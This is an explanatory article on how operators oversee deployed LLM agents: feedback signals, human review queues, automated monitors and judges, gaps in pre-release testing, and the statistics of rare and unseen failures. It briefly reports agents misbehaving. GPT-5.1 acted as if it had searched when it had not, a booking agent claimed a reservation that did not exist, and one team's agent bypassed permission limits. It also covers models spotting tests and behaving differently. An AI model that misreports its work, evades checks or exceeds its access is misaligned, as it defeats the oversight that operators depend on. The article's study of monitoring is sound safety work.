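# Human feedback, annotation queues and monitoring as controls over deployed LLM agents

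## Deployed agents and the three ways of watching them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting how a text continues. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, usually by calling software tools to do things such as search a database, edit a file or issue a payment. Organisations now run agents in many fields, including customer service, insurance and software maintenance. These agents make mistakes, which operators learn about in three main ways. Users complain or otherwise react. Staff read records of what the agent did. Automated monitors scan those records, or statistics drawn from them, and flag what looks wrong.

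Operators also test agents before release, but the main reason to watch them afterwards is that those tests are limited. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluation before release takes place in controlled environments, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use. Drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, they found wide agreement that monitoring after release is necessary, but little agreement on how to do it or what to call its parts.

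### One run and its trace

An online shop might use an agent for customer support. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent reads her account, finds the order, looks up the refund policy, calls a refund tool with the order number and an amount, and replies that the money is on its way. That sequence, from request to final result, is one run.

The next customer with a cracked kettle starts another run, which may go differently, because a model's output can vary even on identical input. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task, whose chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. An agent includes both the model and the software that passes requests to it and carries out its tool calls, so a shop that keeps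 the same model but changes what the refund tool accepts has changed its agent and may have broken it.

The trace is the stored record of a run. In the kettle case, it would hold the customer's message, the shop's standing instructions to the model, every tool call with its arguments and result, any intermediate reasoning the system records, and the final reply. An engineer can work out from a good trace that the agent refunded too little because the policy search returned last year's page.

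A trace doesn't record what happened outside the software. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run, its word for the trace, from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end the transcript by saying the flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation. Similarly, the refund tool may return "accepted" and the payment may fail overnight, which the shop can discover by checking its ledger. Even if the payment arrives, the trace doesn't show whether the agent solved the customer's problem. She may really have wanted a working kettle by Saturday, or she may give up and telephone, creating a record in another system that nobody connects with the first.

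Before release, the shop can test the agent offline on prepared tasks, with criteria for success set in advance. Anthropic outlines such a test for a refund request. Code checks that the ticket ended as resolved and the refund as processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A second language model then grades matters that are harder to check with code, such as whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up.

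Production is live use, in which the agent's outputs and actions affect real users or systems. Rao and colleagues count a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", so a pilot with fifty real customers qualifies. Some checks from the test still work in production, such as comparing a refund with a limit. But the shop no longer has a prepared answer to compare the agent's reply with, because nobody foresaw this customer's message. Rao and colleagues list the lack of such reference answers among the barriers to monitoring.

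### Quality failures and safety failures

An agent fails on quality when its work is wrong, incomplete or useless, for example when it quotes the wrong return window or promises a refund but never calls the tool that issues it. It fails on safety when it takes a harmful or unauthorised action, such as paying out more than its limit or showing one customer another's data.

A single run can both do the work badly and exceed the agent's authority. Suppose that two customers share a name and the agent opens the wrong account. It refunds the other customer's order and quotes that customer's home address in its reply to the woman who ordered the kettle. The work is bad because she has received neither a refund nor a kettle. The agent has also moved funds and disclosed personal data without authority.

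The distinction between quality and safety failures matters here mainly because it affects who is likely to notice. A customer who receives nothing will often complain, but one who receives ten times the price of her kettle has good reason to keep quiet and may well give the conversation five stars. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring more finely, into functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts, and acknowledge that the categories overlap. In their scheme, quality failures fall mostly under functionality and human factors, and safety failures mostly under security and compliance.

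### Who judges, when, and how much they see

With user feedback, the person the agent served judges its work. Users can give feedback during the run, by interrupting or correcting the agent, or weeks later, when a refund has failed to appear. Only they know what they wanted, but they do not see the tool calls. If the agent refunded a stranger and its reply left out the address, the user could not tell from the reply. Together, users witness nearly every run that serves a person, but only a small, self-selected group report anything, and Anthropic notes that they rarely explain what went wrong.

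In human review, an employee or outside expert reads and judges the trace, usually hours or days after the run. Many teams organise this work as an annotation queue, a managed list of traces for people to label against written criteria. A reviewer can see the mistaken account lookup that the customer could not. But at five minutes a trace, one person can review fewer than a hundred in a working day, which is under 1% of the traffic for a shop with 10,000 daily runs.

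A monitor is an automated process that reads production traces or statistics and flags suspected failures. It may be a rule (alert when a refund exceeds the price of the order), a statistical alarm (alert when refunds per hour double) or a model judge that compares each reply with the policy. Monitors can work within seconds and cover every recorded run, although an operator who pays for each call to a model judge may prefer to grade a sample. Even a monitor that reads every trace can miss a failure if the traces omit the evidence of it. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of a system after deployment, including user feedback and human review.

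### When watching becomes control

Auditors and security engineers sort controls by what they do to an unwanted event. A preventive control stops it, a detective control reveals it, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage. In the shop, a refund tool that rejects any amount above the order's price is preventive. A nightly comparison of refunds with returned parcels is detective. Recovering a mistaken payment and switching off the refund tool while engineers look for the fault are both corrective.

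User feedback and human review after the fact are detective controls, and they correct nothing until someone acts on them. A thumbs-down that sits in a database has no effect on the next customer. In workshops that Rao and colleagues held, one participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. Pausing an agent or rolling back a release requires someone with the authority and the technical means to do it, which a dashboard does not provide.

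Whether a check is a preventive or detective control depends on when it happens. A model judge is preventive if it checks a refund request before the tool executes it and can block it, but detective if it checks the trace an hour later. Similarly, an employee who must approve each refund above a certain sum prevents bad ones if she checks carefully, while a colleague who reads the trace on Friday can only find them.

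The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasizes preventive control activities. The same reasoning applies to agents, especially when an action is hard to undo. The shop can probably recover a mistaken payment, but once a customer has read the stranger's address, even a detective control that works perfectly can't undo the disclosure.

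### What operators do at present

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of current practice. It draws on a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, both conducted between April and November 2025. The survey received 306 valid responses, and the main figures describe the 86 that concerned systems in production or in a pilot. All questions were optional, so many of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

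The 20 interviewed teams rely heavily on preventive design. Sixteen had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance and left the agent to complete each one. Six gave their agents read-only access. An agent diagnosing a server fault, for example, could propose a repair, but an engineer had to carry it out. Three let agents act only in a sandbox, a copy of the environment cut off from live systems. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the user it was serving, and reported that the agent could bypass those restrictions where documents and tools had conflicting permissions.

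The agents also stop often. Among 60 survey answers, 68% put the limit at ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, and 47% put it at four or fewer. Some of these stops may not involve oversight, because the survey question was how many steps an agent could take until "user input" was required. A support agent that pauses to ask which of two kettles arrived cracked would count, even if nobody checks its work.

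Pan and colleagues write that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human judgement for evaluation. That figure represents about 23 of 31 responses, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around 15 percentage points either way. Respondents could select every method that gave them confidence in their system's output, so the answers show that these teams use human evaluation, but "primarily" is an interpretation. The human category covered expert review, manual citation checks, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to expose its weaknesses), some of which happens before release. The 74% is therefore a poor guide to how many teams have people regularly reading production traces.

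Model judges came second, at 52%, and 39% of respondents reported both. In the interviews, every team with a model judge paired it with human review. On two of these teams, one automating insurance claims and the other assisting cloud engineers, the judge gives each response a confidence score. Experts review the low-scoring responses, plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones to catch cases where the judge is confident but wrong.

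Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions of a system to different users and compare the results. This is partly because it often takes time to find out whether an agent's output was correct. The insurance team learned of errors through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals, whereas a compiler and a test suite can check a coding agent's work immediately.

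Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Their filter also removed retired systems, so operators who withdrew an agent after a failure are missing from the main figures. They advise treating the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. That seems right, especially since the data are now about a year old.

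A larger but less detailed survey helps answer a question they leave open: how many organisations record traces and how many evaluate them. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026) reports 1,340 responses to a public questionnaire that ran from 18 November to 2 December 2025. LangChain makes software for building agents and sells LangSmith, a product for tracing and evaluating them, so it has a commercial interest in finding that everyone records traces and too few evaluate them. Its public survey also probably attracted people who already use such tools. Almost two thirds of the respondents worked in technology, and about half worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people.

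| Practice | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability (any means of inspecting what the agent does) | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Online evaluation (grading of live runs) | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation at all | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Of all respondents, 52.4% ran offline evaluations on test sets. Among organisations that evaluated their agents, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used model judges. Pan and colleagues found a similar figure for model judges.

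If the percentages in the right-hand column share a base, at least 26.7% of the respondents with agents in production kept detailed traces but did not evaluate live runs (71.5 minus 44.8). Those organisations may still open a trace when a customer complains, which is a reasonable use of traces, but the customer has to notice the error first. Even then, the customer who was refunded ten times what she paid is unlikely to report it.

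## What it means for offline testing to miss a failure

Suppose the shop finds at the end of the month that its agent has refunded some customers ten times what they paid. The shop's engineers had tested refunds before release, and every test passed. The reason the tests missed the fault determines whether the engineers should now write better tests or watch the live agent more closely.

Offline testing misses a failure when the failure is present in production but the tests the operator ran before release did not reveal it. The failure counts as missed whether it was very hard to find or nobody made much effort to find it.

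### Four ways to miss a failure

The simplest reason offline testing misses a failure is that no test covered the situation. For example, an agent might refund too much only when a customer has paid partly with a gift card, and none of the prepared tasks included one. Tests of coding agents have similar gaps. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent in JetBrains programming tools, and studied the one-third that had at least three user messages. Many benchmarks draw their tasks from bug reports and feature requests, but people in these sessions asked for much more varied work, including planning, code review and questions about the project, and switched between kinds of work midway.

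Testers have no accepted way to tell when they have tested an agent enough. For conventional software, they can count the lines of code that the tests execute. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that such counts do not capture which tools an agent chooses or what sequence of steps it follows. The paper cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered qualities such as security, performance or resilience.

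Alternatively, the test environment may have differed from production. The engineers may have tried a gift-card order with a mock refund tool that rejected excessive amounts, while the real tool accepts them. Tests can also simulate the users. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave that role to 451 people across 165 tasks and kept the agent the same. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people. The simulated customers supplied all their information at the start and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where people would object. As a result, the simulations overstated how often the agent succeeded.

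A test can also measure the right property too noisily. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of tasks an unchanged agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst attempts at the full set. If that share has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of their results, then by the usual formula a team needs about nine attempts at the full set with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop, and about 36 to detect a one-point drop. Teams often run far fewer. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that when two coding agents on the same model are compared on three runs each, the weaker one scores higher in 28–44% of possible draws.

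Finally, the failure may have occurred in the tests without anyone measuring it. If the shop checks that a refund arrived but not whether the reply disclosed someone else's address, an agent can pass while leaking addresses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. OpenAI had no category for this new behaviour before release.

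Tests can miss the same behaviour for different reasons at different times. By the time of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues were tracking calculator hacking, but they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and production had 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between their test environment and production.

### Missed, or impossible to catch

Claiming that offline testing could not have caught a failure is much stronger than claiming that it missed the failure. Each of the four kinds includes cases where it is hard to say whether the stronger claim is true.

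Whether offline tests could have covered a failure depends on how specifically one describes it. Suppose a courier goes bankrupt two months after the agent's release, and customers ask for refunds on parcels locked in its warehouse. Nobody could have written a test about that bankruptcy, but a tester could have included a case in which some supplier fails, and the agent might have made the same mistake there.

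Environment failures are hard to test for safely. The most realistic test of a refund agent would let it issue real refunds, which could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues tried to avoid this problem using about 120,000 coding-agent runs from inside OpenAI. A second model simulated the results of tool calls, using a copy of the code, records of past calls and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulation for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked those resources. This suggests that testers can reproduce more of production than they usually do, although a run can look realistic without containing the failures that a real system would cause.

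When measurement is noisy, the limit is usually the budget. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including such a failure. A test of 30 million would probably include one, but few operators could afford it.

Nobody measured calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it. They established this afterwards, for one fairly common behaviour, and describe the evidence as limited. Still, it shows that a failure that surprises a developer in production could sometimes have been detected by an offline test. Other properties are harder to test offline. For example, the shop can't learn before release whether customers will stop checking their refunds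 after a year of dealing with a reliable agent.

The claim that only monitoring could have found a failure depends on which offline tests monitoring is compared with. The tests the operator ran are a low standard. The best tests the operator had the resources to run are a fairer comparison, but someone has to work out what those would have been.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test will miss many rare failures because it is small. If each run fails with probability p, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

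1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent fails on 0.1% of runs, a team that tests it on 500 runs has only about a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure. At the same rate, an operator with 100,000 live runs a day would have about 100 failures daily.

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If an agent fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 clean runs, the limit is 0.6%, which could mean 600 failures a day at 100,000 runs a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

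These figures assume that testers recognise every failure they see. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found that a model judge caught 54.8% of the failures in a labelled sample. With that judge, the chance of finding a failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs drops from 39% to about 24% in a 500-run test. If the test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 1.1%.

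The formula also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of live use. Running 25 tasks 20 times each gives 500 runs but only 25 situations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each request its own probability pᵢ of producing the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of the (1 − pᵢ) terms, and a few unusually risky requests may account for most of it.

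Jones and colleagues use this to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. They estimate the probability that each test request will produce a bad output, including requests that produced nothing bad when tried once. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities how the maximum will grow with the number of requests. Using 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. That is precise enough to help decide whether a risk deserves attention, but testers have to name the behaviour in advance and draw the test requests from the same distribution as the live ones.

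Statisticians estimate the chance of seeing a new kind of failure with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 for counting species. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 500 test runs revealed 30 kinds of failure that each appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind is 30/500, or 6%. This is because when many kinds have appeared just once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared yet.

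Developers usually want to check such an estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good enough, so they are likely to stop at a lucky moment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and this limit remains valid however often the developer checks. The method works like a series of bets that the chance is below some value. The bettor gains money on each run without a new kind of failure and loses money on each run with one. Once a bettor who started with 1 unit has 20, the method rules out that value at 95% confidence.

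Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection gathered from open-source developers. At the start, the chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure was about 15%. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that it had fallen below 10%. Progress was slow partly because a model had sorted the failures into 538 narrow categories; broader categories would repeat sooner. Li and colleagues also note that their limit doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, and that no sampling method can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if an extremely unlikely one could do arbitrarily large harm.

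### Tests built from production traffic

Replaying real conversations is the most direct way to make a test resemble live use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A model judge then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate in production. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

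Replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time in categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately challenging prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was not significantly better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and its estimate was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. Replay therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

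Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than conventional test runs are, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked a model whether a run came from a test or from production, it labelled 98.9–100% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The share for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real ones. The main results, however, concern single replies in ordinary chats and exclude business customers and conversations with attached files. OpenAI ran the study on its own models, using data that outsiders can't inspect.

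Other teams have turned production sessions into fixed tasks. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 132 tasks built at Meta from requests that developers had typed to a coding assistant. Each task comes with tests that fail without the requested change and pass with it. Running the benchmark is faster than running an A/B test, which takes weeks and exposes users to the weaker version. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks, and the top three were too close to rank.

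This benchmark is seriously limited for finding missed failures, though, because Jha and colleagues kept only sessions with a single request whose resulting code the company had approved and merged. If an agent got a task so badly wrong that the developer gave up, the session left no merged code and could not become a test. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, address the single-request restriction by grouping related conversations and code changes into longer pieces of work, from which they made 242 tasks. However, when Slinko and colleagues split 700 benchmark tasks into several steps to imitate real conversations, the agent's costs roughly doubled but its success rate showed no stable change.

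Simulated users can be used when an operator has no suitable recordings, and make it easy to repeat a comparison many times. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes earlier work in which simulated users detected usability improvements between two versions of an interface. They are less reliable for measuring how an agent will do with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also exposed different failures than people did.

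Together, these methods could close much of the gap between testing and production for an established agent. But replay requires recordings of an earlier deployment, which a new agent doesn't have. Even with recordings, the shop would have no gift-card conversations to replay in the month it introduced gift cards.

### The argument for monitoring

The case for monitoring an agent after release rests on five premises:

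1. Live conditions differ from test conditions.
2. Some failures occur only, or mostly, in live conditions.
3. Those failures leave a sign.
4. Someone or something recognises the sign.
5. Recognition comes soon enough to reduce the harm.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why an operator would want monitoring, but whether it works depends on the last three. If each of those three held independently for 80% of the failures that tests miss, monitoring would reduce the harm from only about half of them (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

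The best objection to premise 1 is that future traffic will mostly resemble past traffic, which operators can replay. Williams and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. But they compared successive chat models with similar uses, and they warn that the result may not hold after a large change in a model's capabilities. Premise 1 is strongest for new agents, tools and groups of users.

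Premise 2 is worded "only, or mostly", and at least the "mostly" version holds, because a rare failure that is equally likely in every run will mostly occur in production, where most of the runs are. The "only" version is weaker ground, since one can argue that "it only happens in production" often means that the tests were poor, and calculator hacking supports this objection.

Premise 3 is more doubtful. If the shop's catalogue lists a kettle at the wrong but believable price of £45, the agent will refund £45, and every step in the trace will look normal. Dubey found that monitors can't detect such errors from the trace alone and need an outside source to check against. Other failures show up in how users react. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorates are about twice as likely to contain misaligned behaviour by the model. That helps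 investigators decide which conversations to check, but a customer who doesn't know that her refund was too small has no reason to sound annoyed.

Even if there is a sign, a reviewer or monitor may overlook it. Dubey had planned on a model judge that would catch 90% of failures, but the judge tested caught only 54.8%. It caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted information entered the run. A statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-information cases. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for a combination of methods than for any single method, though Dubey's results come mostly from small models on research tasks.

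As for premise 5, the harm may already have happened. Dubey also examined 771 failed runs from another research group's collection, and 61% of them ended within three steps of where the failure began. That leaves little time to correct the run in progress, but detection can still protect later users. If a fault causes 100 failures a day, finding it after one day instead of 30 prevents about 2,900 of them, if the operator then fixes it. The objection still holds for a single irreversible act, such as disclosing a stranger's address.

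### Measuring what monitoring adds

An operator can't judge its monitors by the number of alerts, because that number leaves out the failures the monitors missed. The operator also needs to know whether a test would have found the same failures. For each failure discovered in production, engineers can try to reproduce it with the tests they had at release, and then with a broader set. If only the broader set reproduces it, the failure is a candidate for a regression test and weak evidence that monitoring was indispensable.

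Engineers can estimate how many failures a monitor misses by planting known faults, preferably in copies of real runs so that no customer is harmed. Suppose they plant 20 faults and the monitor catches 15, or 75%. If it also finds 30 natural failures, and those are as easy to catch as the planted ones, there were about 40 natural failures in total and it missed about ten.

Natural failures may well be harder to catch than planted ones. One of Dubey's monitors detected 48% to 100% of planted loops, depending on the dataset. In a loop, an agent repeats the same action. Among natural failures, the monitors caught only one of three cases in which the agent invented a result. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the contrast is a good reason to treat a monitor's score on planted faults as an upper limit on detecting natural ones.

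Random audits avoid this problem. Reviewers choose runs at random, whether or not a monitor flagged them, and label each one carefully. If 1% of runs fail, an audit of 1,000 runs will find about ten failures. If the monitor flagged six of those ten, its estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%. If a failure occurs in only 0.1% of runs, the same audit would find about one case, which is too few for a useful estimate of the monitor's detection rate.

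A model judge can reduce the number of verified labels needed, provided that people also check a random share of the runs it passes as successful. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, this method reduced the verified labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but increased the sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943. It therefore suits an operator with plenty of recorded runs and few reviewers.

Capture–recapture estimates how many distinct failures nobody has found. Biologists developed it to count animals by catching and tagging some, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used the method to estimate how many faults software has.

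Suppose that users report 40 distinct failures, an audit finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The audit found 12 of the users' 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all failures, then its own 30 imply a total of 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so an estimated 42 remain unseen. Because only 12 failures appear on both lists, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 65 to 130 from chance alone.

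The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a failure on the users' list is no more or less likely than any other to appear in the audit. If reviewers choose traces because customers have complained about them, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. An overlap of 24, for example, would give an estimated total of 50 failures, with only four unseen. If reviewers skip runs that already have a complaint, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

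Independence can also fail when nobody coordinates the lists, because some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 180 failures, of which 60 are conspicuous and 120 are silent, producing no error signal a person can act on. Users report 40 of the conspicuous ones and none of the silent ones. Reviewers find 30% of the conspicuous ones (18) and 10% of the silent ones (12), for a total of 30. About 12 of the 18 conspicuous ones are also among the 40 that users reported. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 100, but 122 failures remain unseen instead of 42.

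If the reviewers had been equally good at finding silent failures and visible ones, the estimate would have been correct even though users missed every silent failure. This is a reason to give reviewers evidence that users lack, such as tool results and payment records. Frequency causes a similar bias, since a common failure is more likely to appear on both lists than a rare one. The estimate is usually best read as a minimum.

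Reviewers also have to decide when two reports describe the same failure. If a customer writes "wrong amount" and an auditor writes "gift-card balance ignored", reviewers may count one fault as two, which shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate. *Population size estimation with capture-recapture in presence of individual misidentification* (2023) examines this problem in animals identified from traces of DNA. It found that when researchers caught few animals more than once, the data could barely determine the population size unless the researchers already knew the misidentification rate. The shop could measure its own error rate by having two people independently match the same sample of reports.

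## User feedback and what it leaves out

Most operators first hear of failures from users, whose reports cost almost nothing to collect. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a star rating, a complaint or a bug report. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the operator interprets as a judgement. For example, if a customer asks a support agent the same question three times, the operator can guess that she is dissatisfied with the answers.

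### What users do when an agent goes wrong

A user can stop an agent, refuse to let it act or undo what it did, and the software can record each of these actions. But a user may also take any of them when the agent has done nothing wrong.

| Signal | What it may mean | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption: the user stops a run midway | The agent is doing the wrong thing | The user already has what she needed |
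| Rejected action: the user refuses permission | The action is wrong or dangerous | The user would rather do that step herself |
| Reverted edit: the user undoes a change | The change was faulty | The user was comparing two designs and chose the other |
| Repeated request: the user asks again | The first answer failed | The user wants a second version to choose from |
| Handover: a person takes over the case | The agent couldn't do the job | Company policy reserves large refunds for staff |

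The absence of a signal is also ambiguous, because a customer who doesn't ask again may be satisfied or may have decided to shop elsewhere.

The most detailed figures on such behaviour come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reports on its coding agent, Claude Code. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic plausibly attributes the difference to how people supervise the agent. Beginners tend to approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. Experienced users approved all actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Interruptions could therefore nearly double as an operator's customers gain experience, even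 if the agent doesn't change.

Anthropic also had a Claude model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. This group includes both the agent's errors and details the user forgot to mention. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help, in 7% the user wanted to take the next step alone, and in 5% the user's requirements had changed, so at least 19% of interruptions did not indicate a fault. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the classifications against the conversations.

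Human involvement also becomes less common as the work gets harder. Among agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Operators will get fewer user reactions on the runs where an agent has the most chances to go wrong.

Approvals are even harder to interpret than interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to run a command or take a similar step, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The 97% approval rate could be sensible, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%)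 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier still let 11% through, but he agreed that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will stop checking. An approval in the log is therefore very weak evidence that an action was safe. Rejections are rarer and probably worth reviewing.

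### Why ratings are a biased sample

Explicit ratings avoid guesswork about what a user meant, but most users never give one. People tend to rate a session when something delighted them or, more often, when something broke. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. If the users who gave ratings were a random sample, a few hundred ratings would be enough for a good estimate.

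Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 sessions, 9,000 good and 1,000 bad. Satisfied customers rate 1% of the good sessions, and dissatisfied customers rate 10% of the bad ones. The shop receives 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so its dashboard shows a 47% success rate (90/190), although the agent succeeded in 90% of sessions.

More generally, if a share q of sessions is good, satisfied users respond at rate r₊ and dissatisfied users at rate r₋, then

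thumbs-up / thumbs-down = [q / (1 − q)] × (r₊ / r₋)

In the example, the true ratio of good to bad sessions is 9 to 1. Dissatisfied customers are ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, so the ratio in the ratings is 0.9 to 1. Increasing the number of ratings from 190 to 19,000 would reduce the margin of error from about seven percentage points either way to less than one, but the estimated share of good sessions would still be 47%, when the true share is 90%.

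The shop could watch the trend in ratings instead of the level, but the trend is useful only while response rates stay the same, and the shop can't tell from the ratings alone whether they have. If the agent improves from 90% to 95% good sessions and customers keep responding at the same rates, the dashboard will rise from 47% to 66%, which greatly exaggerates a real improvement. If the shop instead moves the rating button and satisfied customers become twice as likely to press it, the dashboard will rise from 47% to 64% even though the agent hasn't changed.

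### Correcting for who responds

Pollsters face a similar problem when, for example, older people answer surveys more often than younger ones. They correct for it with post-stratification, in which they divide the population into groups, estimate the answer within each group, and average those estimates weighted by each group's true size.

The shop could do this by topic. Suppose that 2,000 of its sessions concern refunds, of which 60% are good, and 8,000 are product questions, of which 97.5% are good. Customers rate 10% of the refund sessions and 1% of the questions, regardless of how well they went. The shop receives 200 ratings about refunds, 120 of them positive, and 80 about questions, 78 of them positive. The plain average is 198/280, or 71%. Weighting each topic by its share of sessions gives the right answer:

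0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 97.5% = 90%

This works because customers within each topic were equally likely to rate good and bad sessions. If dissatisfied customers in both topics were instead ten times as likely to respond, as in the earlier example, and 90% of sessions in each topic were good, only 47% of each topic's ratings would be good. Any weighted average of the two would also be 47%.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how much selection bias distorts user ratings. They used a public collection of model responses already scored by GPT-4, and counted the 62% that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good. They grouped the requests into 18 topics by text similarity and discarded the roughly half that fitted no topic. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated some responses, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to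 do so. The plain average of the ratings gave an estimate of 26% good responses. Post-stratification, which reweights the ratings by topic, raised the estimate only to 36%.

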